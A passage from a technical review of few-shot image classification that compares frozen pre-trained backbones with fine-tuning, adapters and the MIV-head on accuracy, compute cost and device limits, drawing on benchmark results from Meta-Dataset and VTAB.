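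Freezing weights saves memory only in some designs. A frozen convolution does not need its input for the backward pass, because $g_x = W^{\top}g_y$ does not contain $x$. But a TSA adapter takes the same input as the convolution beside it, so that input must still be stored to train the adapter. TinyTL's adapters reduced MCUNet's memory by 40%, from 906 MB to 542 MB. In a vision transformer, attention multiplies activations by other activations, so its backward pass needs stored values even if all the weights are frozen.

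### Measured times

Bronskill and colleagues give the most detailed timings, measured on one NVIDIA Titan RTX GPU with 24 GB of memory. Their tasks came from ORBIT, a dataset of phone videos that blind and low-vision people recorded of their own belongings. Judging by the operation counts, an average task had about 3,000 support frames, several times as many images as a large Meta-Dataset task.

The table compares a prototypical network, which needs one forward pass, with MAML, which updates all the weights for 15 steps.

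| Backbone and image size | Prototypical network | MAML | Time per MAML step, relative to one forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 84 × 84 | 0.73 s | 36.98 s | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, 224 × 224 | 1.07 s | 65.22 s | 4.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 224 × 224 | 1.72 s | 117.89 s | 4.6 |

The formula predicts a value of 3 in the last column, so real training steps were somewhat slower than the operation count would predict. Scaling the middle row to 400 images and 50 steps gives about half a minute for ordinary full fine-tuning and about a minute for PMF's double pass. A frozen ResNet-18 would take about a seventh of a second.

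Operation counts don't reliably predict which of two different networks will run faster. With 224-by-224 images, EfficientNet-B0 needed 1.21 trillion operations for its forward pass and ResNet-18 needed 5.47 trillion, yet EfficientNet-B0 took 60% longer. Hardware runs some kinds of layers much more efficiently than others.

Running time also depends on how a method is programmed. Another baseline, FineTuner, trained only a linear head on a frozen ResNet-18, but it took 96 seconds with 224-by-224 images because it ran the backbone again at each of its 50 steps. Storing the features after the first pass should reduce this to a few seconds, so 96 seconds is a poor estimate of the time needed to train a head.

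Luo and colleagues give rougher times for the methods in their 2023 comparison:

| Type of method | Examples | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, one forward pass | Nearest centroid, logistic regression | Usually under a second |
| Frozen backbone, trained linear layer | URL | Several seconds |
| Gradients through the backbone | Full fine-tuning, TSA, eTT | Several minutes to several hours |

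The hardware is unspecified, and the time in the last row depends on the size of the support set. The table still places adapters in the same group as full fine-tuning, as the operation counts predict. The longest times probably come from larger backbones and many more passes over the data than the 50 steps in the example above.

In *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification*, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) counted operations for an artificial task with 100 classes and ten 224-by-224 images per class. Big Transfer, which fine-tunes a whole 50-layer residual network, needed 526.3 trillion operations. Their own method, UpperCaSE, rescales the backbone's channels in one forward pass and trains only a linear head. They report 0.8 trillion operations for it with a similar backbone, so Big Transfer needed about 660 times as many.

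That ratio is probably too high. Big Transfer took 500 steps with 128 images each, or 64,000 image passes. If the backward pass counts as $F$, its reported operation count implies about 4.1 billion operations per forward pass. One pass over the 1,000 support images should therefore take about 4.1 trillion operations, not 0.8 trillion. Counting $3F$ per image in training and $F$ per image in the frozen pass, the ratio is 192. Bronskill and colleagues also count the backward pass as $F$, so their published operation counts for MAML are about a third too low, but this doesn't affect their timings.

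These measurements date from 2021 to 2023. Current hardware would speed up both approaches, so the ratio of their running times should change much less than the times themselves.

### Fine-tuning on very small devices

A Raspberry Pi Zero 2 is a cheap single-board computer with 512 MB of memory, and many microcontrollers have only about 1 MB. Fully fine-tuning even a small network may be impossible on such devices. TinyTrain, the method of Kwon and colleagues, instead chooses a few parts of the network to update for each task:

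1. Pass the support images forward and back once, and estimate how strongly the loss depends on each channel.
2. Give each layer a score that rewards importance and penalises cost.
3. Select the layers with the best scores until the memory or computation budget runs out.
4. Fine-tune only the most important channels in those layers.

The score for layer $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{P_i}{\dfrac{|W_i|}{\max_l |W_l|}\times\dfrac{M_i}{\max_l M_l}}$$

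where $P_i$ is the total importance of its channels, $|W_i|$ is its number of weights and $M_i$ is its number of operations. If two layers are equally important but one has half the weights and half the operations, that layer scores four times as high.

The table gives results for MCUNet on Meta-Dataset's nine datasets other than ImageNet, with 200 tasks per dataset. The computation and memory figures are for the backward pass.

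| What trains | Average accuracy | Traffic Signs | Operations per image | Memory | Images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5 | 35.5 | None | None | None |
| Last layer | 54.6 | 55.3 | 1.57 million | 2.03 MB | 1 |
| TinyTL adapters | 66.1 | 78.9 | 26.4 million | 542 MB | 100 |
| Whole network | 66.9 | 82.0 | 44.9 million | 906 MB | 100 |
| Selected channels (TinyTrain) | 69.3 | 79.3 | 6.51 million | 0.89 MB | 1 |

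TinyTrain had the best average accuracy, but full fine-tuning was 2.7 points better on Traffic Signs. The thousandfold difference in memory between the last two rows comes mostly from batch size, because full fine-tuning processed 100 images at a time and TinyTrain processed one. Per image, the difference is closer to tenfold. Kwon and colleagues used large batches for full fine-tuning and TinyTL because both methods' accuracy collapsed with small ones.

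On the Raspberry Pi, full fine-tuning took about two hours and TinyTrain took about ten minutes, for a run of perhaps 25 images and 40 steps. TinyTrain's ten minutes included 20 to 35 seconds to choose the layers and channels. TinyTrain was roughly 12 times as fast, even though full fine-tuning needed only about 2.3 times as many operations, counting the forward pass. Moving data in and out of memory may explain much of the gap between these two ratios. Ten minutes is acceptable when a device can learn a new task overnight, but too long when a user is waiting.

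### When the cost matters

After fine-tuning, classifying a new image takes $F$ of compute, the same as with a frozen backbone. TSA's adapters don't have to add to this, because their weights can be merged into the adjacent convolutions. Fine-tuning therefore makes up a smaller share of the total compute as the classifier labels more images. The table extends the PMF example, with 400 support images, to different numbers of query images.

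| Query images | Total cost, frozen | Total cost, PMF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | $640F$ | $120{,}640F$ | 190 |
| 10,000 | $10{,}400F$ | $130{,}400F$ | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | $100{,}400F$ | $220{,}400F$ | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | $1{,}000{,}400F$ | $1{,}120{,}400F$ | 1.12 |
| 10,000,000 | $10{,}000{,}400F$ | $10{,}120{,}400F$ | 1.01 |

A factory camera that inspects a million parts would therefore use only 12% more computation in total with PMF. In such cases, labelling probably takes longer than training. At five seconds per image, a person needs 33 minutes to label 400 images, so another minute or two of fine-tuning adds little to the total time.

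Combining several fine-tuned networks is an exception, because every query must pass through all of them. An ensemble of nine separately fine-tuned backbones requires $9F$ of compute per query.

Fine-tuning is harder to justify when tasks are short or change often. A robot that meets new objects every few seconds can't wait a minute to learn each set, and it may classify only a handful of images before the next task begins. Bronskill and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when there is one type of task, plenty of data and no tight limit on time or computation, but favour methods that adapt in a single forward pass when a phone or robot has to learn many different tasks from little data.

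Some devices can't fine-tune at all because their software runs trained networks but doesn't support backpropagation, a limitation Hu and colleagues acknowledge for PMF. Patacchiola and colleagues add that even the gradient steps for UpperCaSE's linear head may be slow or unavailable on some portable devices. The nearest-centroid rule still works on these devices, since it needs only forward passes and averages. A device with a network connection could send its support images to a server for fine-tuning, but the user would have to share those images, which may be unacceptable for medical pictures or videos of someone's home.

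## Can a model adapt without gradient updates to its backbone?

A model can adapt to new tasks while its backbone stays fixed, and the best method of this kind, the MIV-head, matches or beats adapters on many datasets. But the MIV-head trains a large head by gradient descent on each support set. Methods that adapt without gradient descent are much faster. They do well on the kinds of images they were trained on, but usually do worse than fine-tuning on other kinds.

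All the methods below leave the backbone's original weights alone, but they differ in what they change for each task.

| Method | What changes for each task | What sets the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Class centroids | Averaging the support features |
| CNAPs, Simple CNAPs | Scale and shift of each channel, and the classifier | A second network's predictions, plus class averages |
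| URT | Weights on several backbones | An attention layer trained beforehand |
| SUR | Weights on several backbones | Gradient descent |
| URL | A linear map after the backbone | Gradient descent |
| CAML | The features, but no weights | A transformer that processes the whole task at once |
| MIV-head | An attention-based head | Gradient descent |

### Predicting scales and shifts

CNAPs (conditional neural adaptive processes, 2019) and its successor Simple CNAPs (2020) use a second network to predict how the backbone should change. As Bronskill and colleagues describe them, the two methods work as follows:

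1. Pass the support images through a small convolutional network, called the set encoder, and average its outputs. This gives one vector $z$ that describes the task.
2. Pass $z$ to a set of small generator networks, one for each adjustable layer of the backbone. Each generator outputs a scale and a shift for every channel in its layer.
3. Apply these scales and shifts inside the backbone, and pass the support images through it to get adapted features.
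4. Build a classifier from the adapted features.

Write $e$ for the set encoder, $g_l$ for the generator of layer $l$, and $h$ for that layer's channel values. With $N$ support images, the adaptation is

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e(x_n), \qquad (\gamma_l, \beta_l) = g_l(z), \qquad h' = \gamma_l \odot h + \beta_l$$

CNAPs uses the predicted scales and shifts as they are, while FLUTE refines the same kind of parameters by gradient descent. Meta-training adjusts only the set encoder and the generators, and the backbone stays fixed throughout. In the version of Simple CNAPs that Bronskill and colleagues tested, the generators have 1.51 million weights, and the scales and shifts apply to 18 layers.

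The two methods build their classifiers differently. CNAPs uses another network to predict the weights of a linear classifier. Simple CNAPs computes the average $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each class's features, then chooses the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_k(x) = (f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

This distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class. In the earlier example, the class averages were 2 apart on a reliable feature and 20 apart on a noisy one. The squared distances are 4 and 400, so the noisy feature dominates the nearest-centroid rule. Dividing by the variances, 0.36 and 100, gives 11.1 and 4, so the reliable feature now has more influence. Simple CNAPs can therefore correct the weighting of some features without training on the support set.

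### Selecting among several backbones

SUR trains a separate backbone on each training dataset. For a new task, it multiplies each backbone's features by a weight between 0 and 1 and joins the results into one long vector:

$$f(x) = [\,w_1 f_1(x),\; w_2 f_2(x),\; \ldots,\; w_8 f_8(x)\,]$$

According to *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, SUR uses gradient descent to set the weight given to each backbone, so that each support image becomes more similar to its own class centroid than to the others. For road signs, it might give high weights to the ImageNet and Quick Draw backbones and almost no weight to the one trained on mushrooms.

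SUR learns only eight numbers, one weight per backbone, so it has little opportunity to overfit. But reweighting can't supply a feature that all eight backbones lack, and every image has to pass through eight networks. URT keeps the eight backbones but avoids gradient descent on the new task. Its attention layer, trained on many simulated tasks, computes the weights directly from the support features.

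URL distills the eight backbones into a single network trained to imitate all of them, so each image needs only one pass. For a new task, URL learns a linear map that recombines the network's final features and applies the nearest-centroid rule. The comparison with TSA showed that this is enough for familiar datasets but not for unfamiliar ones.

### Classifying in context

CAML (context-aware meta-learning, 2023) uses an idea from language models, which can often perform a new task after processing a few examples in their prompt. A frozen image encoder turns each image into a feature vector. CAML attaches a second vector that marks the class of each support image, or "class unknown" for the query image. A transformer then processes all the vectors together, and CAML predicts the query's class from the output at the query's position.

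In the road-sign task with five photographs per class, the transformer would receive 25 support vectors and one query vector. The class markers are arbitrary (stop signs might be class 1 in one task and class 4 in another), so the transformer has to classify the query by comparing it with the labelled images. All its weights stay fixed on a new task, but attention lets the support images change how the transformer represents the query.

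### Why predicted adaptation can fail

CNAPs, URT and CAML all depend on a network that has learned how to adapt, and that network must itself generalise. Meta-training can include thousands of tasks, but if they come from eight datasets, the network learns to adapt to only eight broad kinds of images and may not produce sensible scales for a ninth.

Gradient descent has an advantage here because it measures the error on the new task's own labels. If a scale makes two kinds of road sign harder to separate, the support loss rises and the next step can correct it. A scale that is predicted only once is not corrected this way. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier result that predicted channel scales did not improve out-of-domain accuracy, but scales trained on the support set did.

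CNAPs also can't adapt its backbone to a task's labels, because its set encoder receives only the support images. The method uses the labels only to build the classifier. If one task sorts a set of images by the position of a shape and another sorts the same images by its orientation, CNAPs predicts the same scales for the backbone in both.

### A test on less familiar tasks

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is a harder test of this kind of generalisation. Its "natural" tasks mostly use ordinary photographs, its "specialised" tasks use satellite and medical images, and its "structured" tasks require predicting properties such as an object's position, distance or orientation. The revised version has 18 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, so most have more data than a typical Meta-Dataset task.

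*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* found that meta-learned methods trailed ordinary fine-tuning on VTAB. The table combines that paper's results with Bronskill and colleagues' results for Simple CNAPs. MD-v2 is the revised Meta-Dataset, Finetune is Meta-Dataset's own baseline, and Big Transfer here is a small version with an 18-layer backbone.

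| Method | Fine-tunes the backbone? | MD-v2 | VTAB, all | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | No | 60.3 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 28.7 |
| SUR | No | 71.3 | 43.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 27.2 |
| CrossTransformer | No | 71.6 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 34.1 |
| Simple CNAPs | No | 73.9 | 51.4 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 30.8 |
| Proto-MAML | Yes, 10 steps | 64.2 | 45.0 | 45.7 | 70.7 | 31.5 |
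| Finetune | Yes, 100 steps | 63.4 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 72.9 | 49.4 |
| Big Transfer | Yes, 500 steps or more | 71.5 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 53.0 |

Both fine-tuning baselines beat every frozen method on VTAB overall, but the methods use different backbones, image sizes and training data, so most of their results are not directly comparable. The prototypical network, Proto-MAML and Finetune can be compared directly because all three start from the same 18-layer ImageNet network, use the same image size and train on the same datasets. Finetune beats the prototypical network by 15.4 points.

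Proto-MAML scores low even though it fine-tunes its backbone, so a frozen backbone isn't the only reason meta-learned methods trail. It fine-tunes for only 10 steps, and its VTAB results improved when it used Finetune's learning rate and 100 steps. Big Transfer also had an advantage because its learning rate and number of steps came from a small search on VTAB's own validation images, while the other methods were tuned on validation tasks from Meta-Dataset.

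SUR can fail when none of its backbones covers the new domain. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 24.2%, while the Finetune baseline scored 83.2%. SUR has one backbone for handwritten characters and another for photographs, but none trained to recognise characters in photographs. A frozen backbone can do much better on this task, though. The CrossTransformer, trained only on ImageNet, reached 67.2%.

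### Where Simple CNAPs succeeds

Simple CNAPs has the highest MD-v2 average in the table, but its advantage comes from datasets represented in its training data. That data included classes from six of the eight MD-v2 test datasets, whereas Big Transfer trained only on ImageNet.

| Test datasets | Simple CNAPs | Big Transfer, 18-layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that Simple CNAPs trained on | 79.2 | 72.7 | +6.5 |
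| Traffic Signs | 65.8 | 75.4 | −9.6 |
| MSCOCO | 50.0 | 60.0 | −10.0 |
| Five natural VTAB tasks, without house numbers | 68.0 | 65.5 | +2.5 |
| House numbers | 51.0 | 83.4 | −32.4 |
| Position of a white shape on a black background | 12.3 | 98.6 | −86.3 |

Simple CNAPs does well on ordinary photographs even when the dataset is new, perhaps partly because its EfficientNet backbone is stronger than Big Transfer's ResNet-18. It does much worse on house numbers and shape positions. Excluding the shape-position task alone reduces Big Transfer's average lead on the structured tasks from 22 points to 13.

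The predicted scales seem to help on some unfamiliar images. Bronskill and colleagues trained a prototypical network on images of the same size. It averaged 79.7% on the six familiar datasets, about the same as Simple CNAPs, but Simple CNAPs scored higher on Traffic Signs (65.8% vs. 53.5%) and VTAB (51.4% vs. 46.1%). The two methods also measure distance differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the scales and how much from Simple CNAPs' Mahalanobis distance.

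Adaptation matters less when test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. In ORBIT, a dataset of phone videos of people's belongings, the test users were all new, but their videos were similar to the training videos. With an EfficientNet backbone, Simple CNAPs correctly identified the object in 91.8% of videos without clutter, compared with 87.5% for MAML, and adapted in about 3 seconds, a small fraction of MAML's time. But a plain prototypical network reached 91.2%, so the predicted scales added almost no accuracy.

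### The MIV-head

The strongest evidence for freezing the backbone comes from the MIV-head, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025. MIV stands for multiple-instance verification, the problem of checking whether a query matches anything in a bag of items, some of which may be irrelevant. The MIV-head treats each class's support images as such a bag, because a frozen backbone may represent some of them badly.

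The MIV-head needs more than one feature vector per image. With a 50-layer residual network, it uses two grids of patch features. The last block of layers gives a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels, and the block before it gives a 14-by-14 grid with 1,024. The head then works as follows:

1. Combine each grid into a single vector, giving more weight to useful patches.
2. For each class, combine the support images' vectors into a prototype, giving slightly more weight to images that resemble the query.
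3. Compare the query with each class's prototype, using cosine similarity.
4. Combine the scores from the two blocks and choose the class with the highest total.

The first step uses a learned vector $\theta$. If $h_p$ is the feature vector of patch $p$, the weights and the combined vector $m$ are

$$a_p = \frac{\exp\left(s\,\theta\cdot h_p/\lVert h_p\rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(s\,\theta\cdot h_q/\lVert h_q\rVert\right)}, \qquad m = \sum_p a_p h_p$$

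where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training starts with $\theta = 0$, which gives every patch the same weight, as in ordinary averaging. In a road-sign task, training could then raise the weights of patches that show the digits and lower those of patches that show trees. The head also repeats this step on coarser versions of each grid and learns how to weight the results.

The fourth step combines the two blocks' scores for class $k$ with a smooth version of the maximum:

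$$s_k = \ln\left(e^{s_{k,1}} + e^{s_{k,2}}\right)$$

Suppose "stop" scores 6 and 2 in the two blocks, while "no entry" scores 4 and 5. The formula gives "stop" 6.02 and "no entry" 5.31, so one strong match outweighs two moderate ones. Averaging would instead favour "no entry", 4.5 to 4.

For each new task, the MIV-head trains from scratch for 40 steps on the support set, using altered copies of the images as extra queries for classes with few examples. It requires no meta-training. With the 50-layer network, the head has 15.7 million trainable weights, almost three times as many as TSA's adapters.

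### Accuracy against adapters

Xu and colleagues compared the MIV-head with adapter methods on the same backbones and test tasks. They drew their own random samples from Meta-Dataset to avoid the shuffling fault. These are the results for a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet with class labels:

| Dataset | Nearest centroid | TSA | MIV-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 50.4 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
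| Aircraft | 54.7 | 78.9 | 84.4 |
| Birds | 81.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| Textures | 83.7 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| Quick Draw | 57.2 | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| Fungi | 44.9 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| VGG Flower | 86.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Traffic Signs | 49.7 | 73.6 | 78.6 |
| MSCOCO | 57.0 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| Average of these nine | 62.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 35.6 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
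| Chest X-rays (ChestX) | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

The MIV-head beat TSA on eight of the nine Meta-Dataset datasets, including Traffic Signs. TSA scored about five points higher on both CIFAR datasets, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Xu and colleagues suggest that the frozen features of such low-quality images may not contain enough information to separate the classes, in which case the backbone would have to change.

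None of the methods did well on chest X-rays. These tasks have five to seven classes, so guessing is right about 17% of the time. Even with an average of 47 labelled images per class, neither the adapters nor the MIV-head exceeded 28.2% accuracy with any of the main backbones that Xu and colleagues tested. The ImageNet features may lack the necessary information, or the classes may be very hard to tell apart from so few images. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

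The MIV-head's advantage also depends on how the backbone was trained. The table lists average scores over the nine Meta-Dataset datasets, with the adapter's first and the MIV-head's second. The adapter is TSA for the residual networks and eTT for the transformers.

| Backbone | Pre-training | Standard tasks | Five classes, one image each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With class labels | 74.6 → 78.3 | 58.5 → 60.6 |
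| ResNet-50 | Self-supervised (DINO) | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.3 → 56.1 |
| Small vision transformer | With class labels | 75.8 → 76.8 | 59.9 → 61.4 |
| Small vision transformer | Self-supervised (DINO) | 80.3 → 79.1 | 64.0 → 62.1 |

The MIV-head's lead shrinks or disappears with self-supervised backbones. Xu and colleagues also tested it on a DINO transformer that divides images into smaller patches, where it reached 80.4%, about the same as eTT's 80.3%. But eTT ran out of memory on that backbone, so its score comes from the version with larger patches.

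Some of the MIV-head's lead over TSA comes from the altered training images, which TSA did not use. Without them, the MIV-head's average with the supervised ResNet-50 fell to 76.3%, cutting its lead from 3.7 points to 1.7. The TSA scores may also be slightly low. With an 18-layer backbone from the original TSA work, Xu and colleagues' version of TSA averaged 69.9%, compared with the published 71.9%. They attribute the gap to the shuffling fault, but Li and colleagues had already shuffled their road-sign images. Both TSA scores were higher than the MIV-head's 68.7% on that backbone.

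Other ways of tuning the backbone still did better on Traffic Signs. LN-Tune, which trains only the layer-normalisation parameters, scored 77.0% with the supervised transformer, against 68.2% for the MIV-head. Xu and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but as a rough comparison, the MIV-head scored 77.6% with a DINO transformer, about ten points below PMF's fine-tuned score with a similar transformer. PMF's meta-training and its extra labelled tasks may account for part of that difference.

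### A fixed rule is different from a trained head

With the same frozen supervised ResNet-50, the MIV-head averages 15.6 points higher than the nearest-centroid rule. A low nearest-centroid score therefore does not prove that the backbone needs to change, as the support vector machine's result on road signs also suggested. TSA improves on the nearest-centroid rule by 11.9 points, which is less than the MIV-head's gain. The clearest evidence for TSA over the MIV-head comes from the CIFAR datasets.

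Training the head isn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues also tested Baseline++, a simpler classifier trained on the support set, which averaged 66.8% with this backbone. That is only 4.1 points better than the nearest-centroid rule. The MIV-head's larger improvement depends on combining trained pooling with features from an earlier part of the network, as an experiment without altered training images shows:

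| Blocks used | Trained pooling and prototypes? | Nine-dataset average | Omniglot | Birds | Traffic Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | No | 62.7 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 49.7 |
| Last two | No | 64.7 | 61.2 | 75.9 | 49.3 |
| Last | Yes | 70.3 | 61.0 | 86.4 | 62.9 |
| Last two | Yes | 76.3 | 73.2 | 86.7 | 74.8 |

On Traffic Signs, the earlier block did not help with simple averaging, but it added 11.9 points when the head was trained to use it. The earlier features must therefore contain information about road signs that is obscured by averaging. This weakens the case that the backbone discards such information, although some of it may be missing from the final block.

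Using a third block lowered the full method's average from 78.3% to 76.3%, so more features aren't always better. The choice of patches mattered most on Traffic Signs, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 68.9% when Xu and colleagues replaced the weighted combination of patches with a plain average.

Making each prototype depend on the query seems less important. In a separate test with a DINO transformer, weighting all of a class's support images equally lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy on MSCOCO by 2.3. With the ResNet-50, replacing the entire prototype step with an average lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Much of that step's benefit may therefore come from its other trained layers, though the two tests used different backbones.

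### The cost of training a large head

Unlike adapters, the MIV-head passes the support images through the backbone only once. Compared with eTT on the DINO transformer, the MIV-head typically needed less than half the operations and 50 to 70% of the time. Compared with TSA, it typically needed under 20% of the operations and 60 to 80% of the time. Time fell less than the number of operations did, probably because GPUs run the backbone's large calculations more efficiently than the head's many small ones.

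The MIV-head took 81 seconds on an average Traffic Signs task using an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU, compared with 125 seconds for eTT. That is still far slower than Simple CNAPs or the nearest-centroid rule.

Most of the computation happens in the head. Passing an average Aircraft support set through the ResNet-50 once takes 1.4 trillion operations, at about 4.1 billion per image. Adapting the MIV-head takes 12.7 trillion, about nine times as many. For Fungi, the ratio is about 40. Fungi tasks have 27 classes on average, compared with ten for Aircraft, and the head computes a separate prototype for each combination of query and class. Fungi also has fewer images per class, so the head trains on more altered copies.

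The model also has to compare each new query with all the support images, so classification takes more computation as the support set grows. Classification took about 1% of the total time in the experiments, but the share would be larger for a service that labels millions of images. A nearest-centroid classifier stores only one vector per class.

The MIV-head can work with a backbone that the user can't modify, such as one behind a company's online service, as long as the service returns patch features from several blocks. If it returns only one vector per image, the user can still train a linear classifier or apply the nearest-centroid rule, but can't use the parts of the MIV-head that helped most on road signs.

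## Does stronger pre-training remove the need to fine-tune?

Stronger pre-training makes frozen backbones much more accurate, but it hasn't removed the benefit of fine-tuning. With five labelled images per class, full fine-tuning adds about seven points to CLIP's accuracy, about as much as it adds to that of a small network trained on 64 classes. Larger training sets help most with the subjects they contain, such as birds and aircraft, and have helped much less with handwritten characters and road signs.

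### Frozen and fine-tuned accuracy rise together

Luo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 trained networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks from the nine Meta-Dataset datasets other than ImageNet, using 2,000 tasks per dataset. The table gives average accuracy for six of the networks. The cosine head is a cosine-similarity classifier trained on frozen features. ViT-B is a base-sized vision transformer.

| Backbone | Training | Nearest centroid | Cosine head | Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning minus nearest centroid |
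|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 | mini-ImageNet, class labels | 66.96 | 69.52 | 74.89 | +7.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DINO | 78.30 | 81.05 | 83.20 | +4.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, class labels | 78.96 | 81.51 | 84.92 | +6.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, class labels | 80.65 | 82.77 | 88.48 | +7.8 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, DINO | 81.23 | 84.44 | 88.04 | +6.8 |
| ViT-B | 400 million captioned images, CLIP | 83.04 | 84.20 | 90.26 | +7.2 |

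The strongest network in the table was 16.1 points more accurate than the weakest with the nearest-centroid rule and 15.4 points more accurate with fine-tuning. Excluding the two MAML networks, as before, fine-tuning improved the accuracy of all 23 networks by between 4.9 and 10.5 points.

Fine-tuning adds about as many accuracy points when the pre-trained model is stronger, so it removes a larger share of the remaining errors. It eliminated 24% of the errors ResNet-12 made with the nearest-centroid rule, 28% of the label-trained ResNet-50's, and 43% of CLIP's.

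Switching to a better backbone can raise accuracy more than fine-tuning a weaker one. Replacing ResNet-12 with the ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels raised frozen accuracy by 12 points, while fine-tuning ResNet-12 added 7.9. But frozen CLIP, which was pre-trained on about 300 times as many images as the ResNet-50, scored slightly below the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with either head in the table.

The cosine head closed 43% of the gap between the nearest-centroid rule and fine-tuning for the labelled ResNet-50, but only 16% for CLIP. More elaborate heads can close more of it, as the MIV-head did on ImageNet backbones. The gap in the last column therefore includes the benefits of both updating the backbone and using a better head.

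These averages don't show which datasets account for the gap, and they don't isolate the effect of training data because the networks also differ in size and design. ResNet-50 and ViT-B are easier to compare because both were trained on ImageNet labels. Moving from ResNet-50 to ViT-B raised frozen accuracy by 1.7 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 3.6, so the stronger network gained more from fine-tuning.

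One result from Hu and colleagues is more favourable to frozen features. They pre-trained a ViT-B with BEiT on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, then meta-trained it on eight datasets. Without fine-tuning, it averaged 82.8% on Meta-Dataset, close to the 83.1% their small transformer reached with fine-tuning. But eight of the ten datasets in this average were in-domain, where fine-tuning added little.

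### More classes help more than more images

Luo and colleagues also trained networks on parts of ImageNet to see how the amount of training data affects frozen features. They varied the number of images per class in one experiment and the number of classes in another. They repeated each setting with five random selections and always used the nearest-centroid rule at test time.

Adding classes kept reducing the error, while adding images to existing classes soon stopped helping much. For networks trained with class labels, the average error followed a power law in the number of training classes, much as the fine-tuning error did in the number of support images. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and the measurements fit one almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.999 for ordinary supervised training and −0.995 for prototypical networks. This is probably because more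 photographs of beagles mainly help a network recognise beagles, while new classes require it to learn new distinctions.

The power law describes an average, and two datasets did not follow it. On Omniglot and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, the error first fell and then rose as the training set grew, especially for supervised networks. A prototypical network trained on some of Omniglot's characters makes almost no errors on others, so the dataset isn't inherently hard. The larger ImageNet training sets seem to have made the features less suited to these tasks.

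A higher ImageNet score also does not reliably mean better features for other datasets. Among 36 supervised networks, lower ImageNet error went with higher few-shot accuracy on Aircraft, Birds, Textures, Fungi and VGG Flower until the error fell to about 23%, a level the best networks reached in 2017. Below that level, lower ImageNet error went with worse few-shot accuracy. There was no clear relationship on Quick Draw, Traffic Signs and Omniglot.

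ImageNet accuracy tracked few-shot accuracy much more closely among 32 self-supervised networks. The best of them averaged over 83% on few-shot tasks, more than any of the 36 supervised networks. Training on labels may make a network specialise in ImageNet's categories, which would fit the earlier evidence of supervision collapse.

### A network trained on 300 million images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes limit how strong the pre-training in these experiments can be. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* tested a much larger network, BiT-L, which is a version of Big Transfer with 101 layers, each three times the usual width. BiT-L was pre-trained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images.

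BiT-L fine-tunes all its weights on every task, so its results reflect both very large-scale pre-training and fine-tuning. The table compares it with the same large network and a frozen 34-layer CrossTransformer, both trained only on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Large network, ImageNet | Large network, JFT (BiT-L) | CrossTransformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 72.4 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Aircraft | 78.3 | 93.3 | 85.3 |
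| Birds | 91.0 | 97.1 | 72.9 |
| Textures | 87.1 | 89.0 | 77.3 |
| Quick Draw | 65.1 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| Fungi | 60.7 | 62.6 | 48.0 |
| Traffic Signs | 76.2 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| MSCOCO | 69.7 | 76.4 | 51.4 |
| Average | 75.1 | 79.4 | 71.6 |

BiT-L has the best average, but it trails the much smaller CrossTransformer by eight points on Omniglot and eleven on Traffic Signs. It is also two points behind on Quick Draw, but that difference could easily be chance because each Big Transfer score averages only 60 tasks, which gives a margin of error of almost four points on that dataset. SUR, which selects among frozen backbones, clearly beats BiT-L on both Omniglot (92.8%) and Quick Draw (81.7%), but it was trained on other classes from those datasets.

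On Traffic Signs, the way a network is fine-tuned seems to matter more than its size or training data. Meta-Dataset's Finetune baseline reached 85.3% accuracy with an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. An 18-layer version of Big Transfer, with the same training dataset and image size, reached 69.5%.

The two methods differ in their normalisation layers, learning rates, optimisers and heads. The head alone explains a good part of the gap in their scores, because replacing Finetune's cosine head with a linear one lowered its Traffic Signs score by about ten points. BiT-L's low score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that its features are poor, since a better fine-tuning procedure might have raised it considerably.

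### Removing aircraft, birds and fungi from the training data

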